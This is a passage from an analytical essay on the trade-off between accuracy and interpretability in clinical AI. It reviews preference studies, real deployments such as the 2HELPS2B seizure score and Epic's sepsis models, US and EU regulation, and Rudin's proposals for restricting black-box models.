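The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), helped to commission the juries. The ICO's *Project explAIn* (2019) lists the witnesses. One argued for accuracy and one for explanation, while others described the trade-off and the law. The jurors then chose between three invented systems for each of four decisions. With a full explanation, someone could trace the system's reasoning from start to end. With a partial one, they would know which variables mattered but not how. These are the combined votes:

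| Decision | 75% accurate, full explanation | 85% accurate, partial explanation | 95% accurate, no explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing a stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching donor kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Shortlisting job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Choosing offenders for rehabilitation instead of prosecution | 15 | 13 | 8 |

In the medical cases, jurors thought mainly about lives saved and kidneys wasted. One group compared getting a transplant to winning a lottery, where "you just need to know that you won". Jurors also doubted that patients could do much with an explanation, because patients couldn't change the facts behind the decision. But a rejected job applicant could use one to improve, and an offender could use one to challenge a biased decision. Jurors cared less about accuracy in recruitment because they didn't think there was necessarily one best person for a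 job.

The jurors had time to think and heard both sides, so their votes are better evidence of considered opinion than a quick survey. But there were only 36 jurors, and they discussed the cases together, so their votes aren't independent. The witnesses also differed between cases. Jurors heard from a kidney patient waiting for a donor and a stroke charity's support worker on the medical decisions, but on the other two they heard from recruitment staff and criminal justice experts, who would use the systems but not be subject to them.

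The size of the accuracy gap matters even more. Per 1,000 patients, the fully explained system would make 250 mistakes and the unexplained one 50. The organizers picked these figures to make the choice clear and did not claim that real systems differ this much. Few of the comparisons on tabular data found a gap close to 20 percentage points, so the votes are weak evidence of what people would prefer at a hospital whose readable model is one percentage point less accurate.

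### What happened when explanation cost accuracy

*Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 people in the US and UK. Four of the samples were representative of their country's population in age, race and gender. In the first studies, people rated how important it was for an AI to be explainable, "even if it performs accurately", for 20 uses ranging from medical treatment to organizing photographs. The average rating was about 3.7 out of 5 in both the US and UK representative samples.

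The researchers then varied the stakes and the scarcity of the resource in five decisions made by an AI: allocating vaccines, sending help after a hurricane, reviewing insurance claims, hiring, and giving standby passengers seats on a flight. Each decision had four versions, combining high or low stakes with high or low scarcity. People rated explanation as more important when the stakes were high (by 0.33 standard deviations) and when the resource was scarce (by 0.19). Telling another group that the AI was 60%, 70%, 80% or 90% accurate made little difference to their ratings.

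The last two studies were the first in which people had to trade accuracy against explanation. They moved a slider between an AI that was "completely accurate" but "not at all explainable" and one that was the reverse. On average, they leaned towards accuracy, and they leaned slightly further when the stakes were high or the resource was scarce, the same conditions that had made people value explanation most in the earlier studies. The two results are compatible, because high stakes can make both qualities matter more while increasing the value of accuracy by a larger amount.

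The preference for explainability was mild, though. In the largest study, with 1,344 people, the average answer was only about a quarter of a standard deviation from the midpoint, judging by the reported test statistics. The effects of stakes and scarcity were tiny, at 0.06 and 0.03 standard deviations. One might have expected a much stronger preference for accuracy, since an AI that is "not at all accurate" is useless however explainable it is. Many people may have used the slider to ask for some of each. Nussberger and colleagues warn that their definition of accuracy mentioned "mistakes", which could have pushed people towards accuracy.

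### Patients who chose the explanation

The largest survey found the opposite preference. In *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients*, Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025) surveyed 13,806 patients at 74 hospitals in 43 countries during 2023. Of those who answered the question about the trade-off, 70.2% chose the explainable AI over the more accurate one, with majorities on every continent, from 62.8% in Asia to 80.8% in South America.

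But the question described the explainable AI as having "a high degree of accuracy" and the other as having "a higher accuracy". Patients could reasonably assume the difference was too small to matter. Many might have answered differently if the question had mentioned 200 extra mistakes per 1,000 people. The hospitals also surveyed whoever was willing to fill in the form, so the percentages may not represent all their patients.

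### Choice experiments

In a choice experiment, respondents choose repeatedly between hypothetical systems that differ in several ways at once, and researchers estimate from the choices how much each feature mattered. *Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (Ploug, Sundby and colleagues, 2021) reports one such experiment with 1,027 Danish adults. Whether a doctor or the system was responsible for the final decision accounted for 46.8% of the weight in their choices. Explanation accounted for 27.3%, testing for discrimination 14.8%, and performance only 6.6%.

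The estimates also give a rough exchange rate between explanation and performance. Each level of a feature has a score, and a system with a higher total is more attractive. These totals assume that the systems are otherwise the same:

| System | Score for explanation | Score for performance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| As explainable as a doctor's decision, equally good | 1.106 | −0.319 | 0.787 |
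| Less explainable than a doctor's decision, equally good | −0.270 | −0.319 | −0.589 |
| No explanation, significantly better than a doctor | −0.836 | 0.267 | −0.569 |

On average, the Danish respondents would readily give up the difference between "significantly better" and "equally good" performance for an explanation as good as a doctor's. They valued a partial explanation about as much as that difference, so the last two systems in the table almost tie. These preferences can't be converted into percentage points of accuracy, because the survey gave no numbers. The survey also included no system that performed worse than a doctor, and Ploug and colleagues acknowledge that including such systems would probably have given performance more weight.

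Participants in newer experiments have mostly preferred accuracy. *Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 27 studies of this kind, covering 30 uses of AI in health care. Effectiveness, which includes accuracy, was the most important feature in 17 of the 30. Explainability came first in one study and last in another. However, only 11 of the 27 studies included explainability as a feature, so the rest could not rank it.

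A feature's weight also depends on the range of values tested. In one Chinese experiment in the review, diagnostic accuracy ran from 60% to 100%, a difference large enough that almost anyone would care about it. In a survey of skin patients, *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* found closer weights, 26.6% for explainability and 20.6% for diagnostic accuracy. Of those patients, 41.6% said they wouldn't rely on an AI whose decisions neither they nor their doctor could trace.

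The review by Zhang and colleagues doesn't report how many percentage points of accuracy people would give up for an explanation, which is the figure a hospital would most like to know. The trade-offs it extracted are in money or time. Australian women, for example, would accept another 0.7 minutes of waiting for each extra percentage point of accuracy in breast screening. An experiment could measure the trade-off between accuracy and explanation by asking people to choose between explained and unexplained systems with accuracies of, say, 85%, 88% and 90%.

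### What clinicians say in interviews

For *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications for computerised interpretation* (2025), Hughes-Noehrer, Channer and colleagues interviewed 23 UK clinicians about software that reads electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity. Most said they didn't need to understand how an algorithm reached its result as long as high accuracy was guaranteed. Some compared the algorithm to their own judgement, which relies partly on instinct after years of practice. A doctor who signs off ECGs in an emergency department said, "I actually want to know less", because staff there are already overwhelmed.

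A few disagreed because they thought an explanation would show them an algorithm's weaknesses and help them reassure patients. Most of the clinicians also liked pictures marking the part of the ECG the software had used, even if they didn't ask for its full reasoning. The researchers were developing an explainable algorithm, so they had no obvious reason to understate the demand for such an algorithm.

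These answers describe an ideal product, because they depend on guaranteed accuracy and a hospital can't promise that its black box will always be right. The clinicians mostly distrusted the ECG software they already had. One called it "wildly inaccurate", and several had learned early in their careers to ignore it.

Staff were more worried about opaque advice when they talked about tools already in use. For *Evaluating accountability, transparency, and bias in AI-assisted healthcare decision-making*, Nouis, Uren and Jariwala (2025) spoke to 40 clinicians, administrators and developers in one National Health Service trust in England. A senior doctor asked how he could explain an alert to a patient if he couldn't see the logic behind it. A junior doctor feared that the patient would blame him if an AI wrongly recommended an invasive test. Participants also wondered how clinicians could defend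 such a decision in a legal dispute. In one laboratory, software flagged red blood cells that might indicate a rare anaemia but gave no reason, so staff had to investigate by hand.

Of the 40 people, 28 thought clinicians should be responsible for what happens to patients. Someone who expects to answer for a decision understandably wants to know the reasons for it. But the study covered a single trust, and people with strong views may have been more willing to take part.

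### Why the answers differ

Surveys that don't mention a loss of accuracy tend to find strong support for explanation. Diprose and colleagues found that 88% of 170 doctors preferred explainable AI, but they didn't ask the doctors to give anything up for it (cited in van der Veer and colleagues). *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients* reports that over 70% of the German physicians surveyed fully agreed that they wanted to be able to retrace an algorithm's steps.

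Wording can't explain all the disagreement. *Patients' Perspectives on the Implementation of AI in Radiological Diagnostics* describes German focus groups in which about half of the patients who discussed the issue had no problem with a black box if it was proven to perform better, while roughly as many heard the same argument and still objected.

Some of the remaining difference probably comes from people's roles. Patients already depend on decisions they can't check, but a doctor who uses a black box gives up part of a decision she used to make herself and may still have to justify it. Professionals at the ICO's discussions with industry suggested that a clinician may need an explanation more than the patient does.

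Urgency also matters, as the emergency doctor's answer suggests, but it doesn't explain the juries' votes. Jurors thought saving time was less critical for kidney matching than for stroke, yet they voted for the unexplained system slightly more often for kidney matching. Their expectations of human decision-makers may account for the votes better. Most jurors considered explanations less important where a human decision-maker wouldn't normally give one, and they believed that stroke patients seldom ask how doctors made the diagnosis.

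### What a hospital can conclude from stated preferences

Preferences are good evidence about questions of value. Busch and colleagues also asked patients which kind of error they would rather accept, and 46.5% chose an AI that misses almost nothing but often gives false alarms, while 36.3% chose one that rarely gives false alarms but sometimes misses a diagnosis. A hospital could reasonably consider such answers when it sets the threshold for a positive result, because no test of the model can determine how bad a false alarm is compared with a missed disease.

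Surveys can also show what to tell patients. In *Exploring patient and clinician opinions, perspectives and acceptance*, a study of AI for diagnosing prostate cancer, patients generally cared more about how the tool had been tested and how it compared with a pathologist than about how it was developed. Knowing who was responsible for the diagnosis mattered to 82% of them. A hospital can give patients all of this information even if the tool is a black box.

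The juries' votes support van der Veer and colleagues' argument against a law entitling people to an explanation of every AI decision, but they don't show that a hospital may ignore patients who want one. Babic and colleagues would use a readable model to allocate dialysis machines, so that everyone knows the rules beforehand. Most jurors chose accuracy over explanation when the decision was about kidneys, but a majority vote doesn't refute an argument about fairness to the people who lose out.

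Preferences also cannot show which model leads to better care. Jurors had to take the accuracy figures as given, and they were judging systems that made the decision themselves, not doctors who use a model's advice. The juries therefore give only limited support to London's case for accuracy.

Designers have a reason to follow clinicians' preferences, because doctors may ignore a model they dislike. But all the choices in the 27 studies that Zhang and colleagues reviewed were hypothetical. Stated preferences may not predict what doctors do on a ward any better than stated trust predicted behaviour in the apartment-price experiments.

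Clinicians don't all prefer readable models either. Many of those who read ECGs would accept a black box, and their main complaint about the existing software was that it was wrong. They could be less willing to adopt a less accurate model, even if it came with a clear explanation.

Adoption is also useful only if it improves decisions. A designer who followed only preferences might remove steps that doctors dislike but that make them think before accepting advice. It makes more sense to use clinicians' preferences to decide which designs to try first, then measure whether doctors use those designs and make better decisions with them.

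## Models in clinical use and the rules that govern them

Hospitals have used both readable scores and secret commercial models on large numbers of patients, so we have some direct evidence of what such models do on a ward. Most of it comes from observing hospitals after they adopted a model. None of the studies below randomly assigned clinicians to a simple model or a complex one.

### A seizure score that doctors can memorize

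Patients with a brain injury can have seizures that only an EEG can detect. Continuous EEG monitoring requires expensive equipment and trained readers, so hospitals have to decide which patients to monitor and for how long.

2HELPS2B is a scoring system for this decision. Its developers, who included Rudin, built it from 5,427 recordings with RiskSLIM, the program that searches for the best whole-number points. The name lists the items:

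| Part of the name | Finding | Points |
|---|---|---|
| 2H | A repeating pattern faster than 2 hertz (cycles per second) | 1 |
| E | Isolated epileptiform discharges (spikes or sharp waves) | 1 |
| L | Repeating discharges or slow rhythms on one side of the brain, or separate repeating discharges on both sides | 1 |
| P | "Plus" features: extra fast, rhythmic or sharp activity on top of an L pattern | 1 |
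| S | A past seizure, or a recent event that looked like one | 1 |
| 2B | Brief rhythmic bursts that may be part of a seizure | 2 |

For example, a man with a brain haemorrhage would get one point if his right arm twitched yesterday and another if his EEG shows repeating discharges on one side. With a score of 2, his predicted seizure risk would be 27%.

Struck, Tabaeizadeh Fesharaki and colleagues tested the 2HELPS2B score on 2,111 new patients at six centres in the US and Belgium (*Assessment of the Validity of the 2HELPS2B Score*, 2020). About 22% of the patients had a seizure during monitoring.

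| Score | Predicted risk | New patients who had a seizure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | under 5% | 4% |
| 1 | 12% | 15% |
| 2 | 27% | 34% |
| 3 | 50% | 55% |
| 4 | 73% | 75% |
| 5 or more | 88% | 93% |

The AUC was 0.804, close to the 0.819 in the original data. The typical gap between predicted and actual risk was 4.0 percentage points, within the researchers' limit of 5. But the actual risk was higher than predicted at every score of 1 or more, so the score probably underestimates risk slightly at hospitals like these.

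To save monitoring time, a doctor has to use the score early. Struck and colleagues therefore recalculated it from the first hour of EEG alone, leaving out patients who had a seizure in that hour. They recommended enough monitoring to bring the remaining risk of a seizure within 72 hours below 5%:

| First-hour score | Patients | Risk of a later seizure | Recommended monitoring | Risk remaining afterwards |
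|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 594 | 3.1% | 1 hour | 3.1% |
| 1 | 597 | 12.0% | 12 hours | 4.0% |
| 2 or more | 310 | 26.6% | at least 24 hours | 3.1% |

These small remaining risks add up. If doctors had stopped monitoring at the recommended minimum, they would have missed the first seizure in about 50 of these 1,501 patients, or roughly 30% of those who went on to have one. Whether this is acceptable depends on what else the hospital could do with the machines. With a limit of 2% instead of 5%, a patient with a score of 1 would need 29 hours of monitoring.

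The validation is good evidence that the score's risk estimates are about right for patients whose doctors order a long EEG, but weaker evidence for patients who would not normally get one. Struck and colleagues didn't run a complex model on the same patients, so the study doesn't show how much accuracy, if any, is lost by using the short score. An expert still has to read the EEG, because five of the score's six items are findings in the recording.

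### Shorter monitoring and the seizures it could miss

The most impressive figures come from the developers' own hospitals. *Simple Machine Learning Scorecard for Seizures is Saving Lives*, a Duke University article by Kingery, reports that after a year at two hospitals, monitoring time per patient had fallen by 63.6%, which allowed the hospitals to monitor nearly three times as many patients and saved $6.1 million. The second figure follows from the first, since a hospital that spends 36.4% as long on each patient can monitor 2.7 times as many. Despite the title, the article gives no figures on deaths and describes no comparison group.

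The effect was smaller at three hospital campuses in Texas, where Valaparla, Sharma and colleagues (2025) added the score and its recommended monitoring time to EEG reports (*Optimization of continuous EEG monitoring in the inpatient setting*). They aimed to cut monitoring by 30% for patients with scores of 2 or lower and reported a cut of 22.5%.

That figure matches the drop from December, the month with the longest monitoring before the change (28 hours), to February, the month with the shortest monitoring after it (21.7 hours). Averaged over all the patients in the comparison, monitoring fell by about 16%, or about 19% after allowing for the later patients' higher scores. Doctors often ignored the recommendation. Patients with a score of 0 still had 16.4 hours of EEG on average, although the recommendation for that score is one hour. Many of the longest recordings were of patients who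 had survived a cardiac arrest, a group that the validation study had excluded.

*Application of the 2HELPS2B Score for Seizure Detection in the ICU* (Whalen, Aseem and colleagues, 2022) studied 235 intensive-care patients in North Carolina before and after the EEG reader and the ward doctor began discussing the score every day. Monitoring became shorter in every risk group. Doctors found seizures about as often as before in patients with low or moderate scores, but much less often in high-risk patients. The high-risk group was too small to tell whether this drop was due to chance.

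A before-and-after study can show that staff are able to use a score and that their behaviour changed at about the time they started using it. A sudden, large fall in monitoring is hard to attribute to anything else. But in North Carolina the daily conversation may have mattered as much as the score, and a different mix of patients could explain part of any change.

The main possible harm is a silent seizure after the EEG is switched off, which no record would show. Valaparla and colleagues found no clinical seizures in their low-scoring patients after monitoring ended, but acknowledge they can't rule out seizures that only an EEG would show. A trial could solve this by randomly assigning some low-scoring patients to the full 72 hours of EEG, counting their late seizures, and comparing their recovery with that of patients whose monitoring ended early.

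The benefit is clearest where EEG machines are scarce. In an interview with VJNeurology, a neurologist describes a colleague in Mexico City who has a single machine and uses the score to decide when to move it to the next patient. A longer recording for one patient there may leave another with none.

### Epic's two sepsis models

Patients with sepsis are more likely to survive if doctors treat them early. Epic Systems includes a sepsis model in its electronic health record software. The model gives every patient a score from 0 to 100 and recalculates it every 15 minutes. Epic replaced a simple version of the model with a complex one, which allows an unusual comparison between the two.

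Version 1 of the Epic Sepsis Model, released in 2018, was a penalized logistic regression, which keeps its weights small to avoid fitting chance patterns. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic built and tested it on 405,000 patient encounters. The model was a black box because Epic kept its formula secret, though a person could probably have followed much of the formula.

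Epic's sepsis prediction model did badly in outside tests. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) found an AUC of 0.63 in 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan, far below what Epic had reported. For later tests elsewhere, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) gives a range from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. The disagreement was partly about what counts as sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which he considers imprecise.

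Version 2 of the sepsis model, released in 2022, uses gradient boosting, and each hospital can retrain it on its own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems. Version 2 did better at all four, with AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for version 1.

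| Health system | AUC, version 2 | Score that catches 60% of cases | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory (Atlanta) | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth (Cleveland) | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The complex model clearly outperformed the simple one that hospitals had, but this is poor evidence that gradient boosting was the reason. Epic changed the type of model, the training data and the definition of sepsis at the same time, and all four health systems had retrained version 2 on their own patients. A logistic regression with the same improvements might have closed much of the gap, but Wong and colleagues had no such model to test.

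Version 1 had the limits of a simple model, but its formula was not published, which made one of its faults harder to spot. According to Wong and colleagues, it used antibiotics as a predictor, and this may have contributed to its poor performance. Doctors usually order antibiotics because they already suspect an infection, so a warning based on that order may give them no new information. A doctor who read the list of inputs could have objected to this, much as the Pittsburgh doctors objected to the asthma rule.

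Version 2's figures may be slightly inflated because its alerts were live during the study. An alert can prompt a doctor to order the cultures and antibiotics that the study used to define sepsis, which helps make the prediction count as correct. Sepsis rates stayed near their earlier levels, so a large effect of this kind is unlikely.

In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran version 2 of a sepsis prediction model at nine hospitals in the Mass General Brigham system without showing anyone the scores. Across 198,494 encounters, the AUC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis they used. Changing the definition alone moved the AUC by as much as 0.09, which is more than most of the gaps between simple and complex models in this field.

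The overall AUC also overstates how well the model performs for the patients who matter most. About two-thirds of the encounters were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home, and hardly any of those patients had sepsis. Under the definition that gave 0.89 overall, the AUC was only 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department. Much of the model's apparent accuracy came from distinguishing patients who were well enough to go home from those who weren't, which doctors can usually do themselves.

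Both studies found many false alarms. In Wong and colleagues' data, staff would have to evaluate 21 to 35 alerts to find one case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours. Neither study measured whether the model improved patients' outcomes. Even so, Epic reported in August 2025 that 731 hospitals were using version 2 and more than 100 organizations were still using version 1.

### Early warning scores with and without machine learning

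Hospitals also use early warning scores to find patients who are about to get worse, whatever the cause. The best-known simple one is the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), which a nurse can calculate by hand by adding points for measurements such as heart rate, breathing rate and blood pressure.

*Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson et al., 2024) compared how well six scores predicted death or transfer to intensive care within the next 24 hours, using 362,926 patient encounters at seven hospitals in the Yale New Haven system.

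| Score | Type | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| eCART | Commercial, gradient boosting | 0.895 |
| NEWS2 | Public points score | 0.831 |
| NEWS | Public points score | 0.829 |
| Rothman Index | Commercial | 0.828 |
| Epic Deterioration Index | Commercial | 0.808 |
| MEWS, an older warning score | Public points score | 0.757 |

A hospital that replaced NEWS with Epic's index would have lost accuracy and the ability to check the score's arithmetic, while one that switched to eCART would have gained a lot of accuracy. In the hypothetical clinic described earlier, eCART's lead over NEWS2 would mean about 140 fewer false alarms per 1,000 patients. That lead is too large to dismiss, though confirmation by other researchers would be valuable because Edelson helped develop eCART and has a financial interest in it.

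Experts chose the points in NEWS largely by judgement, and this comparison didn't include an optimized scoring system or a GAM on the same records. A better score that was still readable might have closed part of the gap.

### Reweighting a score that nurses already use

Nurses at Johns Hopkins hospitals fill in a fall-risk form with 18 yes-or-no items every shift. Experts had set the points for each item. In *An interpretable data-driven approach to optimizing clinical fall risk assessment*, Ganjkhanloo, Springer and colleagues at Johns Hopkins (2026) used data from about 54,000 hospital stays to find better point values without changing the form or its thresholds. They also required that, for example, being over 80 never count for less than being over 70.

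The existing score had an AUC of 0.86, the reweighted score 0.90, and a version with extra items from the patient's record 0.91. XGBoost reached 0.94 with the same extra items. The researchers still preferred the reweighted score because nurses could keep using a form they understood. In the hypothetical clinic, that choice would cause about 80 extra false alarms per 1,000 patients.

But these AUCs measure how well the models predicted the care nurses gave, not falls. Only 498 of the stays included a fall, and nurses had tried to prevent falls in the patients who seemed most at risk. Ganjkhanloo and colleagues therefore labelled patients by the care they received. Patients counted as high-risk if they steadily got many intensive precautions, such as bed alarms or constant observation, and as low-risk if they got almost none. XGBoost may simply have been better at predicting which patients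 nurses already worried about.

Among the patients in the paper who did fall, the existing score put 37% in its top category, and the reweighted score with extra items put 50% there. But the share of other patients in the top category also rose, from 13% to 24%. The hospital could have achieved nearly the same result by lowering the threshold on the old score. Real falls are also an imperfect test, since precautions may have worked best for the patients whom the old score flagged. Still, the evidence that the new score would prevent more falls is weak. The researchers estimate that it would protect 35 more high-risk patients a week, but they give this figure in one place for the whole health system and in another for a single 500-bed hospital.

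A fall in the six months before admission used to add five points, but it adds none in the reweighted score, and nurses have reason to question that. Perhaps the mobility items already cover the risk, since needing help to move went from 2 points to 6.5. Or perhaps nurses' precautions depend less on past falls than they should, and the model learned the same pattern. It's impossible to tell from the data which explanation is right, but nurses can at least see on the form that past falls add no points. With XGBoost, someone would have had to think of testing for this.

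The researchers also argue that their score is more robust. When they changed how many precautions made a patient high-risk, no item's share of the total weight moved by more than about 3 percentage points, while one item's share in XGBoost ranged from 11% to 35%. This shows that the importance given to each item is more stable in the simple score, but not that its predictions are more stable.

### What US law asks for

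In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and software can be a device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts decision-support software that meets four conditions:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals such as an EEG.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
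4. The professional can independently review the basis of its recommendations, so that she doesn't have to rely primarily on them.

The FDA doesn't read the fourth condition as requiring an interpretable model. In its guidance, the agency asks developers to describe the software's data, methods and test results in plain language, and it lists machine learning among the methods they might describe. A gradient boosting model with a thorough description could therefore qualify. The agency relaxed its approach further in January 2026, when it said it would not enforce the device rules against some software that gives a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate. It had previously expected exempt software to offer a choice of recommendations.

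Software used for urgent decisions is less likely to be exempt from regulation as a medical device, because a clinician in a hurry has little time to review the basis for its output. The FDA's 2022 guidance gave software that detects sepsis or stroke and raises an alarm as an example of a device.

When a doctor has information that the model may lack, a readable model is much more useful to her than a general description. She could see from a list of a sepsis score's inputs and weights, but not from a general description, whether the score already included the antibiotics she ordered an hour ago.

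The first condition also rules out an exemption for models that read images or signals, so the prototype network for EEGs would count as a device however clearly it displayed its reasoning. Devices must meet standards of safety and effectiveness, which don't require an interpretable model either. The FDA has authorized more than a thousand devices that use AI, most of them for reading medical images.

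### What EU law asks for

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, puts its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include AI in medical devices that an outside body must assess, which covers most diagnostic software. The Act also lists other high-risk uses, such as sorting emergency patients by priority or deciding who is eligible for public health services.

The provider of a high-risk system must make it transparent enough for users to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must describe the system's accuracy and limits and, where applicable, include information that helps explain its output. The people who oversee the system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to over-reliance, and override it. A black-box model could meet all of these requirements if it had good documentation and a well-trained user.

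The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of decisions that significantly affect them, but only for the listed uses. If a triage system moved a patient down the queue, the patient could ask for an explanation, but this article gives no such right to a patient whom a diagnostic device misdiagnosed. The explanation must cover the system's role in the decision and the main reasons for the decision, so a hospital can give one even if it cannot follow the model's calculations.

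Under the 2024 text, the high-risk duties were to start in August 2026 for the listed uses and in August 2027 for medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. On either timetable, the duties for medical devices have not yet begun.

An older law, the General Data Protection Regulation, restricts decisions that a computer makes alone. Rudin points out that it requires an explanation, not an interpretable model, and she thought it unclear whether the explanation had to be accurate or complete. The EU's Court of Justice partly clarified this in 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a case about an automated credit check. It held that people must be able to understand which of their data the company used and how, and that giving them a complex formula is not enough. Publishing a model therefore doesn't by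 itself satisfy the law. The restriction seldom applies in hospitals, because a doctor normally makes the final decision.

These US and EU rules require information about the model, and in some cases about the decision, but none of them requires a hospital to use an interpretable model, even when one is just as accurate.

### Rudin's two proposals

Rudin proposes two rules that would change that. The first would ban black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A company that sold a black box anyway could be liable for something like false advertising. The second, weaker rule would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

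She wants a law because the market rewards secrecy. A company can charge for every prediction from a secret model, but it could hardly charge for each use of a score that doctors can remember from its name. The company that designs a score is also unaffected by most of its mistakes, whereas a prisoner may spend years in jail because of a typing error in a complicated score.

On its face the ban does patients no harm, since it applies only when two models are equally accurate. Even London, who objects to giving up accuracy, would have little reason to oppose it on that ground. But it is hard to decide when two models are equally accurate. Epic's sepsis model had an AUC of 0.85 or 0.94 on the same patients depending on the definition, so changing the definition could easily reverse the ranking of two models. Small differences are also hard to measure, as the Pittsburgh team found with its pneumonia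 models.

A regulator would also have to define "interpretable" for each field, and a company could argue that a generalized additive model with thousands of terms is no easier to follow than its own product. An equally accurate interpretable model may exist that no one has found. Rudin makes the seller responsible for looking, but a seller that profits from its black box has little reason to search hard.

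Rudin also raises the objection that a ban applied too broadly could discourage companies from building useful systems. She suggests paying the developer of an interpretable model a lump sum and then releasing the model to the public, and thinks universities and charities might fund such work. A lump sum could suit a seizure score, which changes little after release, but it suits software like Epic's less well because someone has to retrain and maintain the software at each hospital.

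I think the duty to report is the better proposal. It doesn't require anyone to rule on whether two models are equal, and it would have shown how a readable sepsis model performs with the same data and local training as version 2, which Wong and colleagues couldn't determine. It would also let a hospital decide whether to accept a gap like the one between 0.91 and 0.94 in the fall-risk study.

The weakness of this reporting duty is that a company could compare its model with a poor interpretable one, such as a logistic regression with badly prepared variables. Rudin expects the risk of criticism to deter this, but critics can only show that a better interpretable model exists if they have the data, which companies often keep secret too. The duty would work much better if independent researchers could run their own models on the same test patients.

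### Limiting what a system may do

A regulator can also restrict a model's decisions without placing requirements on the model itself. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026) describes a state-approved pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients and reviews prescriptions for the next 400 after the AI issues them. After that, a physician checks a weekly sample.

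The list limits the harm that any one mistake can do, even if nobody understands the model. But if the AI mistakes another skin disease for acne, a mild cream could still delay the right treatment.

The staged review gives the state some evidence before it loosens its supervision, but the review can detect only fairly common errors. If the physician finds no serious mistakes in the first 100 patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. After 500 patients with none, it could be as high as about 0.6%. Those rates may be acceptable for acne creams but would not be for a drug that can kill.

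The review also depends on the physician noticing mistakes, which the experiments with clinicians give reason to doubt, especially after a long run of correct prescriptions. It would be a better check if the reviewer saw the patient's photographs and history before seeing the AI's choice.

This approach is hard to extend to the other models in use. A sepsis alarm or a seizure score does most of its harm when it fails to flag someone, and a list of permitted actions can't prevent that. Reviewing only flagged patients wouldn't reveal these failures. Someone would have to check a sample of the patients the model didn't flag, which for the seizure score would mean running the full 72 hours of EEG on them.
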